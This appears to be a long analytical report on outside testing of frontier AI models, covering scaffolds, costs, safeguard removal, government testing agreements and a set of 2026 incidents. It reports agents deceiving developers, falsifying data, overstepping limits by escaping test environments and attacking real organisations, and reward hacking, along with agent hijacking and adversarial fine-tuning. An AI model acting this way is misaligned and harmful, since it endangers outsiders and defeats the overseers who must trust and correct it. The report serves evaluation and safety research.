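A large token budget is of little use if the agent loses track of what it has done. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a run of 50 million tokens far exceeds it. AISI gave its agents a compaction tool so they could keep more of their history within the window, and Irregular did something similar. AISI couldn't say precisely how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model, though with the same type of scaffold, newer models gained more than older ones.

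Two hacking contests in 2025 showed how far an agent's score can depend on its tools. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that four AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first contest, where they could do everything on their own machines. In the second, many challenges required agents to work with external machines, and most builders hadn't designed their agents for that. The best agent solved 20 of 62. The second set of challenges was also harder, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the tools alone. But an evaluator who used one of these agents to test a model would have risked blaming the model for failures caused by the agent's tools.

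The team behind that best agent spent about 500 hours building it, more than 12 working weeks for one person. An evaluator who has less than a week, as AISI did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, has to use a general-purpose scaffold or borrow the developer's. AISI describes the scaffold it used to estimate time horizons as simple and says stronger ones would raise success rates.

The developer's scaffold is valuable because its engineers have had months to learn which tools the model uses well. Developers also sell agent software to customers, some of whom may be attackers. If the evaluator's tools are worse than the ones on sale, the test can understate what an ordinary customer could do with the model. One fairly easy way to avoid this is for the developer to give evaluators a setup guide, as OpenAI did for METR with its Codex harness in the GPT-5.6 Sol test. This doesn't require the developer to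 share weights or allow fine-tuning.

Using each developer's scaffold makes it harder to compare models from different companies, because differences in their scores can reflect the scaffolds as well as the models. An evaluator could run every model in both a common scaffold and the developer's own, but that would double the number of attempts.

Tools can also create risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute had given agents internet access to match what an attacker would have, and that it tightened controls on that access after some agents acted against real systems. According to Mathur, AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. The Astra models therefore couldn't look up online documentation as a real attacker could, which is one reason to treat their results as a lower bound.

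### What the runs cost and who pays

A single run is not very expensive. In AISI's tests with a 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Help Net Security reports median costs per run on Zero Energy of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which used a median of 73.1 million tokens, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Based on the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, which imply a price of roughly $2.30 per million tokens, an attempt on The Last Ones that used its full 100 million tokens would cost about $230. Ten attempts would cost $2,300, and the 42 needed for a reasonable comparison would cost about $9,700 per model version. These are rough estimates, because prices vary between models and a successful run may stop early.

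Small samples also make it hard to estimate what an attack would cost. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at $230 each, the cost per success is about $770. But the true success rate could be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent, which would put the cost per success between about $380 and $2,100.

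Building a test can take much more work than running it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped the institute, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security design. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises fully managed ranges to other evaluators, with hosting and enough capacity to run several at once. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. If ranges become obsolete this quickly, evaluators will have to keep paying for new ones.

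AISI publishes what its runs cost, but its posts on token budgets don't say whether the institute pays or the developers supply the tokens free. Whoever pays can limit the number of attempts, so a developer that offers a fixed amount of free credit in effect limits how precise the result can be. An evaluator that pays for its own tokens avoids this dependence, but may not have the money. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes AISI, expects that outside evaluators will often be short of resources. It advises them to balance the number of trials against their budget and to run a small trial first.

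Even a well-funded evaluator can be held back if the developer's interface can't handle enough traffic. Based on its median figures, GPT-6.2 Astra uses nearly 5 million tokens an hour, so 12 simultaneous runs would need almost a million tokens a minute. With a lower rate limit, the evaluator would have to run some attempts one after another, and two consecutive runs of GPT-6 Astra would typically take about three and a half days. The evaluator may also need the developer's engineers to fix problems quickly. Mathur reports that an infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's runs. A fault near the end of such a run could waste almost two days of a short testing period.

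### The case against open-ended budgets

More tokens don't always help. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Extra computing seems to help most when the agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program. Even in hacking, some runs go wrong early and never recover. AISI found that cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as more of the tokens go to hopeless attempts.

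AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit on its narrow tasks partly to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon for them. It accepts that scores under the limit understate what the models can do, and it needs separate runs with larger budgets to judge the danger.

Every run also uses time and money that the evaluator could spend on another test. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that stops repeated trials once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned trials without affecting the scores. Those benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics and writing, where trials are plentiful and cost little. The tool could save far fewer trials on a cyber range with only ten planned attempts. It also requires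 more data when a model appears to succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, because the evaluator may be looking for a single rare success.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's national institute for AI evaluation, which suggests deciding first which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests and going further only if they find something. This could save a lot of money when a model succeeds. If a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete The Last Ones, three finished attempts in ten are enough to trigger them, and another 90 attempts would not change that decision. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of 28 per cent, so an evaluator who wants to rule out the ability has a much stronger reason to ask for a larger budget.

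## Government testing in the US and UK: how far safeguards are removed

AISI could test the Astra models on Zero Energy without their cyber safeguards because OpenAI agreed to it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test under voluntary agreements with developers, so what they can learn about a model depends partly on which safeguards its developer is willing to remove.

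### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. Insurance Journal reports that under President Biden the institute concentrated on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards. According to AISI, the British and American institutes had already agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

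On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement from CAISI's parent agency, says the agreements cover testing before and after release as well as other research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, have changed too. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, but Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes the deals with the three new companies as the renegotiated ones. MeriTalk's reading fits NIST's wording better, but NIST doesn't say what changed. The original agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to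 The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

AISI has a similar set of partners. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI's new agreements. The Microsoft partnership covers dangerous-capability evaluations and tests of safeguards.

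Neither institute needs an agreement to test a model with published weights, and evaluators can remove such a model's refusals without the developer's help. CAISI has examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

### What "frequently" promises

NIST says that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". This describes past practice and doesn't commit any developer to continuing it. NIST doesn't say which developers provided such models, or for how many of the 40 or more evaluations, so one company might account for most of the cases.

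"Reduced or removed" is just as vague. It could describe a slightly relaxed filter, a model with one classifier switched off, or a model that never refuses. Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI "will study" models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is a firmer commitment than NIST made.

The text of the agreements might settle these questions, but neither NIST's announcement nor the press coverage includes it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a developer may refuse a request for a less restricted version, how long CAISI gets to test it, or what CAISI may publish afterwards. NIST says the drafters left enough flexibility to respond rapidly to advances in AI. That might let CAISI ask for new kinds of access without renegotiating, or it might mean that access is decided case by case.

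Some tests need a model's safeguards in place, so even a very generous agreement would not lead to their removal every time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such test. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released system. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. CAISI got past those protections about half the time by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. An attacker could then have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI could not have found this way past the protections by testing a version without them.

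### Removing the safeguards in order

The smallest concession is to lift the limits on an evaluator's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research had "high-throughput access" to the model for two days. Apollo ran one simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 of those runs. With 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16 per cent chance of seeing this at all.

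An account's status can also affect the model's answers. OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. An evaluator who asks many questions about pathogens from an ordinary account could easily be flagged, and would then be testing a more cautious model than most customers use. Removing the flag and the request limits still leaves the classifiers and the model's usual refusals in place.

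As a next step, developers can switch off the classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI can switch them off because it is a trusted testing partner, and that it did so for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra with the classifiers off. Astra still refused some questions, which SecureBio excluded from its scores.

How an evaluator counts refusals can change the result. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge related to biological threats. The published percentages imply that it answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong, and refused or avoided 16. If refusals count as failures, Astra scored 63 per cent. If they are left out, as SecureBio does, it scored 86 per cent. OpenAI counts them as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, which gives 90 per cent. OpenAI's warning threshold for this test is 80 per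 cent, so Astra falls below it only if refusals count as failures. On OpenAI's three other tests of laboratory skills, Astra was on the same side of the threshold whether refusals counted as failures or as correct answers.

The developer's system prompt is another layer that evaluators may want to remove or replace with their own. OpenAI doesn't mention the system prompt when it describes AISI's and SecureBio's tests of Astra, so it's unclear whether they did either. AISI's tests do show how much instructions can matter. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when AISI's instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. AISI wrote those instructions itself, but a sentence in a developer's hidden prompt could presumably have a similar effect.

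Sometimes it makes sense to keep the system prompt during testing. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks to compare how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, it kept the normal coding software and system prompt to predict behaviour in everyday use. An evaluator who wants to find the most a model can do has good reason to remove the system prompt, but doing so leaves in place the refusals that the model learned in training.

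A helpful-only version also removes the model's refusals, at least in some subjects. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra that OpenAI calls "bio-railfree". The name suggests that OpenAI removed refusals only for biology, in which case the model might still decline to help with a cyberattack. SecureBio asked it to rebuild biological AI models from published papers without help. Across six tasks, it reached 83 per cent of the published performance on average, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing refusals can still leave abilities hidden, as it did with Cedar and Oak in AISI's auditing game.

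The last possibility is a checkpoint from before safety training. It would never have learned to refuse, but might also lack abilities the model gained later. OpenAI doesn't mention giving outsiders such a checkpoint in its description of the Astra tests. AISI has tested pre-release versions of several models, including a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, but "pre-release" only means the developer had not yet put the model on sale, and safety training may already have been complete. Apollo's pre-release version of Astra, for example, was close to the final model.

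For a model like Astra, there may be no fully trained version without safety training to give evaluators. OpenAI says its work on Astra's alignment began with the choice of pre-training data and continued through the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. If safety training runs through the whole process, an evaluator who asks for an earlier version would get a half-trained model, which could understate the danger more than the finished model's refusals do.

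### Testing Astra with its cyber classifiers off

AISI tested whether pre-release GPT-6 Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack unasked, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. The test examined this tendency rather than the model's maximum ability. Models had recently carried out such attacks on real open-source projects while trying to solve cybersecurity tests.

AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models producing the responses to Astra's commands, so it couldn't reach a real network. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.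 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing correct security reviews.

OpenAI had published a lower figure at the start of September: 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. The 95 per cent range for the true rate is about 9 to 15 per cent, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 12 and 29.2 per cent. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published its figure and may have changed the test, but neither OpenAI nor Help Net Security explains the difference. If AISI tested all three models in the same way, the comparison between them is more useful than either percentage alone.

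The 29.2 per cent figure does not predict how often the released product will attack someone. A simple calculation shows what is missing:

$$r = s \times a \times m$$

Here $r$ is the share of all sessions that end in a completed attack, $s$ is the share that resemble AISI's scenario, $a$ is the rate at which the model attacks in that scenario, and $m$ is the share of those attacks that the product's safeguards fail to stop. AISI's test gives an estimate of $a$. If the safeguards missed 2 per cent of attacks, about 0.6 per cent of sessions that resembled the test would end in a completed attack. The share across all sessions would be much lower, since few customers give a model a near-impossible hacking task and leave it alone. AISI didn't measure $s$ or $m$, and the 2 per cent is only an example.

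The released Astra has cyber classifiers designed to block this behaviour, and OpenAI monitors sessions in which it uses tools. Astra also often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human user could have refused, although many customers let agents run unattended.

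AISI's estimate of $a$ is also uncertain, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. AISI doesn't find this possibility very reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting against targets they had no permission to attack.

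The test is most informative about what could happen if the classifiers fail, but it also matters for customers who get looser safeguards. In December, OpenAI responded to AISI's results on Zero Energy by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter protection against high-risk cyber requests. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI also said that customers need an additional security review for broader access. If broader access means fewer blocks, a model tested with the classifiers off may be closer to what those customers use than to the ordinary product.

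### When the helpful-only version is a different model

A developer can switch off a classifier without changing the model, but often has to train a helpful-only version separately. Two training runs can produce somewhat different models, even when the developer intends them to be equally capable.

OpenAI's biology tests allow a direct comparison. They measure skills that might help an expert design a new biological threat. OpenAI reports helpful-only results for these tests because it has trained its ordinary models to refuse many requests in this area.

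| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only Astra | OpenAI's warning threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |
| Picking the one protein in five that binds to a target (per cent) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30 |

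The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on one. OpenAI gives no margins of error in its discussion of these scores, so the differences may be noise. The helpful-only version scored lower on the first test, which suggests that refusals did not seriously hold the ordinary model back there. An evaluator with only the helpful-only version would have reported 0.35 on that test and slightly understated what the product can do.

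OpenAI tested both versions and, for the protein test, reported the higher score. This is a sensible way to look for danger, though taking the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate ability a little. The differences between the versions don't affect any conclusion here, because both fell well short of every threshold.

Readers also need to know which version produced each score. SecureBio had access to a helpful-only version of Astra, but the record score of 57.8 per cent on a virology test came from the ordinary pre-release model, with refused questions left out. A reader who knew only about the helpful-only access could easily assume that the record came from that version.

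A helpful-only model could be the wrong choice for a test like AISI's supply-chain exercise. Training that removes refusals might also change how readily a model attacks without being asked, so the evaluator could measure a tendency that the released model doesn't have. Switching off the classifiers while keeping the model's training, as AISI did, suits such a test better.

### Why governments get more, and where they don't

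Government evaluators can use secret information that private ones normally can't. To judge a model's answer to a question about designing a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs the correct answer, which is probably secret. It also needs staff with security clearances to read the model's response and a secure place to store it. AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators were uniquely able to use such information in their tests. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of the US government can take part.

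Secrecy laws give developers another reason to trust government evaluators with sensitive versions of their models. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without authority, and both countries can prosecute people who leak classified material. A private evaluator who breaks a non-disclosure agreement mostly risks a lawsuit. These laws deter leaks, but they do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model or an AI agent from misbehaving during a test.

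The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of access. In the Astra tests that OpenAI describes, SecureBio received a helpful-only version, while the published account of AISI's supply-chain test mentions only disabled classifiers. AISI also had two problems that security clearances don't solve. It had too little time to finish its planned tests of how well monitors could oversee Astra as an agent, and on long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from the interface it used.

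Governments also have uses for these models besides testing. Insurance Journal reports that shortly before CAISI announced its new agreements, the Pentagon had arranged to use technology from seven AI companies on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, and was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. A company in such a dispute has reason to ask who else in government could use a version that doesn't refuse, and for what. CAISI's agreements may restrict such use, but outsiders can't check because the text is unpublished.

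## The 2026 test incidents: security risks of models without safeguards

Developers have a broader reason to be cautious about giving anyone a model without safeguards. A model that helps with any request would be useful to a criminal or a hostile state, and each outside tester with access adds another place from which it could leak. Hurel and colleagues, who held three workshops in late 2025 with evaluators, security specialists and staff from frontier developers, report that such concerns have made companies conservative about outside access. In the summer of 2026, several developers and AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during tests. What went wrong in those tests can be compared with the risks developers feared.

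### The security objection

A leak of the model's weights would do the most lasting damage, because nobody can recall them once they are online. Hurel and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in 2023 and which then appeared in full on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. A leaked helpful-only model would be ready for harmful use immediately, but it might not be much more dangerous than a leaked ordinary model, since removing refusals takes very little training. Most of the danger comes from the weights leaking, and an evaluator can test a helpful-only model without holding them.

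A dishonest evaluator could also use a fine-tuning interface to train a model for cyberattacks and then run the attacks through the same account. The developer could close the account if it noticed in time.

Someone else could also steal an honest evaluator's credentials. According to Google's threat intelligence staff, in August 2025 thieves took access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce systems and used the tokens to extract large volumes of customer data. A thief with an evaluator's tokens could use an unmitigated model without breaking into the developer's systems.

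Evaluators who attack a model's safeguards also end up with a record of which attacks work. For example, anyone who stole AISI's notes on the attack pattern it found for GPT-5.5 could have used that pattern against the public product until OpenAI fixed the weakness. Sharing log-probabilities carries a smaller risk, since they could reveal parts of a model's design.

A legal right of access would increase these risks by increasing the number of evaluators. If each evaluator has a 2 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, and breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent with ten evaluators and 45 per cent with thirty. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but the risk grows with the number of evaluators, which is a fair argument against giving all of them the deepest access.

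### AISI's 122 runs

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges and had run seven models on them a total of 122 times. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI found that in 10 of the runs an agent had gone beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations, with 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

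Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. A gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. Some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online, so one bad run could lead to others. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out that they would take such actions.

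AISI ran this test as an outside evaluator, in its own research environment. By AISI's account, GitHub, the software platform where the agents had been active, confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service and helped AISI remove what they had left behind. Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models, but GitHub's involvement makes that hard to believe.

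### An escape at OpenAI and an open network at Irregular

The summer's first disclosure had come a week earlier, on 21 July, and concerned a test that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was working with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on a security incident during the test. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests.

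Anthropic then looked for similar cases among 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened during hacking exercises that used an environment built by Irregular, the cybersecurity evaluation firm. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

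In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

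These incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Such a low rate still matters when evaluators run cyber tests many thousands of times. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so the rate isn't a reliable estimate for other tests.

Anthropic's first count of incidents was also too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, the company found some that its search had missed, which showed a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe (Anthropic, 2026). The company took about seven months to discover the January incident. AISI stopped its own tests within about three days of the first unsanctioned action, although it noticed the problem through general security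 monitoring rather than by watching the test.

OpenAI and Meta had incidents in Irregular's tests too. OpenAI says Irregular notified it of one on 29 July. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, and blamed a misconfigured environment. Irregular agrees at least in part, saying in a statement reported by CyberScoop that it had unintentionally made internet access available. But Irregular's published findings didn't give the total number of incidents, and security experts told The Record that important questions remained unanswered.

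The table compares the three cases with the clearest accounts.

| Test | Who ran it | Internet access | Safeguards removed or reduced | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Outside evaluator, in its own environment | Open on purpose | Cyber classifiers | No live monitoring or clear limits; faulty prompts in some runs |
| Claude in Irregular's exercises | Anthropic, using an outside firm's environment | Open by mistake | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Neither company found the open connection |
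| OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face breach | Developer, internally | Closed, but the models broke out | Refusals of cyber requests | Unknown flaw in the test environment |

### Safeguards, network or set-up

None of these agents could have reached a real target without a route to the internet. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also tested the cyber classifiers from its public model Claude Fable 5 against the first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. A different filter, which blocks dangerous autonomous actions in its coding product, would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests itself on incidents it already knew about, and they don't cover AISI's runs.

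Either barrier would therefore probably have been enough in Anthropic's case. Switching off the classifiers served the purpose of the test, but the open network did not, and Anthropic's instructions assumed the network was closed. Most of the fault therefore lies in the network settings and the two companies' failure to check them.

AISI's case is less clear because it opened the network on purpose, to make the tests realistic and let agents download the tools they needed. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Mistakes in the set-up also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task could not be solved within the rules. But in some other runs, agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

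Anthropic's models attacked real systems even though they still had their safety training. The incidents are therefore evidence against relying on a model's own training to contain it during a hacking exercise. They provide no direct evidence about helpful-only models, the most sensitive version evaluators ask for, because Anthropic's models were not helpful-only versions.

Anthropic has changed its view of how much the models were to blame. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour did not change much, and the model stopped only when the evidence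 was unambiguous.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their rate on the real internet could be lower.

Anthropic found no single cause in its training data but suspects that tasks which reward cheating played a part. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

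Anthropic says its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. AISI argues that its tests are meant to find such behaviour before wider release. That is a good reason to test models without classifiers, but not to give them access to real targets. AISI's later supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra avoided such access by simulating everything.

None of the incidents AISI and Anthropic described involved stolen weights, a hijacked evaluator account or leaked notes on classifier weaknesses. This is weak evidence that such security failures don't happen, because a careful thief may leave no sign and companies disclose few incidents. But the actual danger came from the models' own actions. It also arose when OpenAI tested its models internally, so a ban on outside testing would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

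### What the RUSI matrix covers

In May 2026, two months before these disclosures, Hurel and colleagues published a matrix of the security risks of different kinds of access. It covers closed models and private or independent evaluators, but not government regulators. The ratings draw on published research, reported incidents and the judgement of the workshop participants.

The matrix has a row for each kind of access and a column for each risk. "Theft" means obtaining a working copy of the model, and "rebuilding" means learning enough about how the developer made it to build a similar one. "Tampering" means changing the model, "bypass" means getting around its safeguards, and "weaponisation" means using its abilities to cause real harm. The last three columns cover accidental exposure of sensitive information, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended.

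| Kind of access | Theft | Rebuilding | Tampering | Bypass | Weaponisation | Exposure | Stolen credentials | Lasting access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing outputs | Medium | Low | n/a | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | n/a | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | n/a |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | n/a | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
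| Configuration, including system prompts | n/a | n/a | Low | Medium | n/a | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | n/a | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | n/a |
| Evaluation data and results | n/a | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | n/a |
| Tools, scaffolds and outside connections | n/a | n/a | n/a | Medium | n/a | n/a | n/a | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

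A rating shows how much a kind of access contributes to an attack. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access meaningfully helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings don't estimate how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them.

They consider the right to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. That probably overstates the danger of fine-tuning through an interface. The row also covers direct changes to the weights, and they rate tampering as severe because it affects everyone who later uses the model. A fine-tuning service normally creates a separate version, so the public would be unaffected unless the developer released or reused that version. The high rating for weaponisation still makes sense, because the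 evaluator could use the altered version to cause harm.

The matrix also has no row for a model without safeguards. An evaluator who can only send questions to a helpful-only model seems to belong in the first row, with a medium rating for weaponisation, but so does an ordinary customer whose model refuses harmful requests. The matrix therefore doesn't help a developer decide whether to remove safeguards for an evaluator.

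The trouble in 2026 came mainly from access to tools, scaffolds and outside connections, a row of the matrix that includes network access. The matrix marks weaponisation and accidental exposure as not applicable to this row because of the paper's scope. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may misbehave by itself, but they limit their analysis to risks that people cause or amplify. Their definition of weaponisation requires a human adversary, and their definition of exposure covers leaks of information about the model, so neither includes an agent that attacks a stranger's server while trying to pass a test.

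The accompanying list of protections has a similar gap. It makes developers responsible for every technical measure and treats most procedures and all contract terms as joint responsibilities. But in AISI's incident, the missing technical controls were on the evaluator's own systems, and in the exercises with Claude, an outside firm supplied the environment. The matrix would be more useful if it added a column for harm the model does to outsiders and required evaluators to control their own networks.

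### Protecting the weights and the account

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access. They named the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as one of the places where developers and evaluators could work on one. Several of the measures they list are familiar from ordinary computer security.

An interface that keeps the weights with the developer is the most basic protection. It prevents an evaluator from copying the model directly, but not from collecting large numbers of answers to train an imitation. Limiting the number of requests makes this harder, but also makes test results less precise. An interface also doesn't stop an agent from attacking others. Losing the weights was not the problem in Anthropic's first three incidents, since the company reports that Claude didn't copy itself out in any of them.

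For tests that need the model's internals, a developer can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that shields data even from the people who run the machine. An evaluator could then run approved calculations on the weights without being able to take them. This would suit white-box research better than a hacking test, where the main danger is what the agent sends out.

Testing on the developer's premises could also prevent misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular, because one company would control both the model and the network. But OpenAI controlled both in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Testing there would also make the evaluator more dependent on the developer, which could watch the tests and decide which tools to allow.

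Accounts that expire automatically are easy to set up and guard against access that nobody remembers to revoke. They also limit how long stolen credentials work, but an attacker may not need long. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's tests happened within about three days. METR's test of GPT-5 lasted three weeks, so even an account limited to the test period could have stayed open far longer than an attacker needed. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys and a check on the evaluator's own security before it receives access, which address theft more directly.

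### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Developers can also inspect a fine-tuning job before anyone uses the resulting model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI agent could do this. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after training, and run tests on both versions. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

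The researchers fine-tuned GPT models with eight attacks from earlier studies and five harmless datasets. Each attack had got past OpenAI's existing checks, partly because every training example looked harmless by itself. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, giving 160 audits of harmful fine-tuning jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set. With all its tools and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it detected 56.2 per cent of the harmful jobs.

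That result depends on very little data. With 100 harmless audits, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the detection rate with the same tools fell from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent. With a smaller set of tools, it fell only from 47.7 to 45.3 per cent. The harmless audits also came from only five datasets, far fewer than a commercial service would handle.

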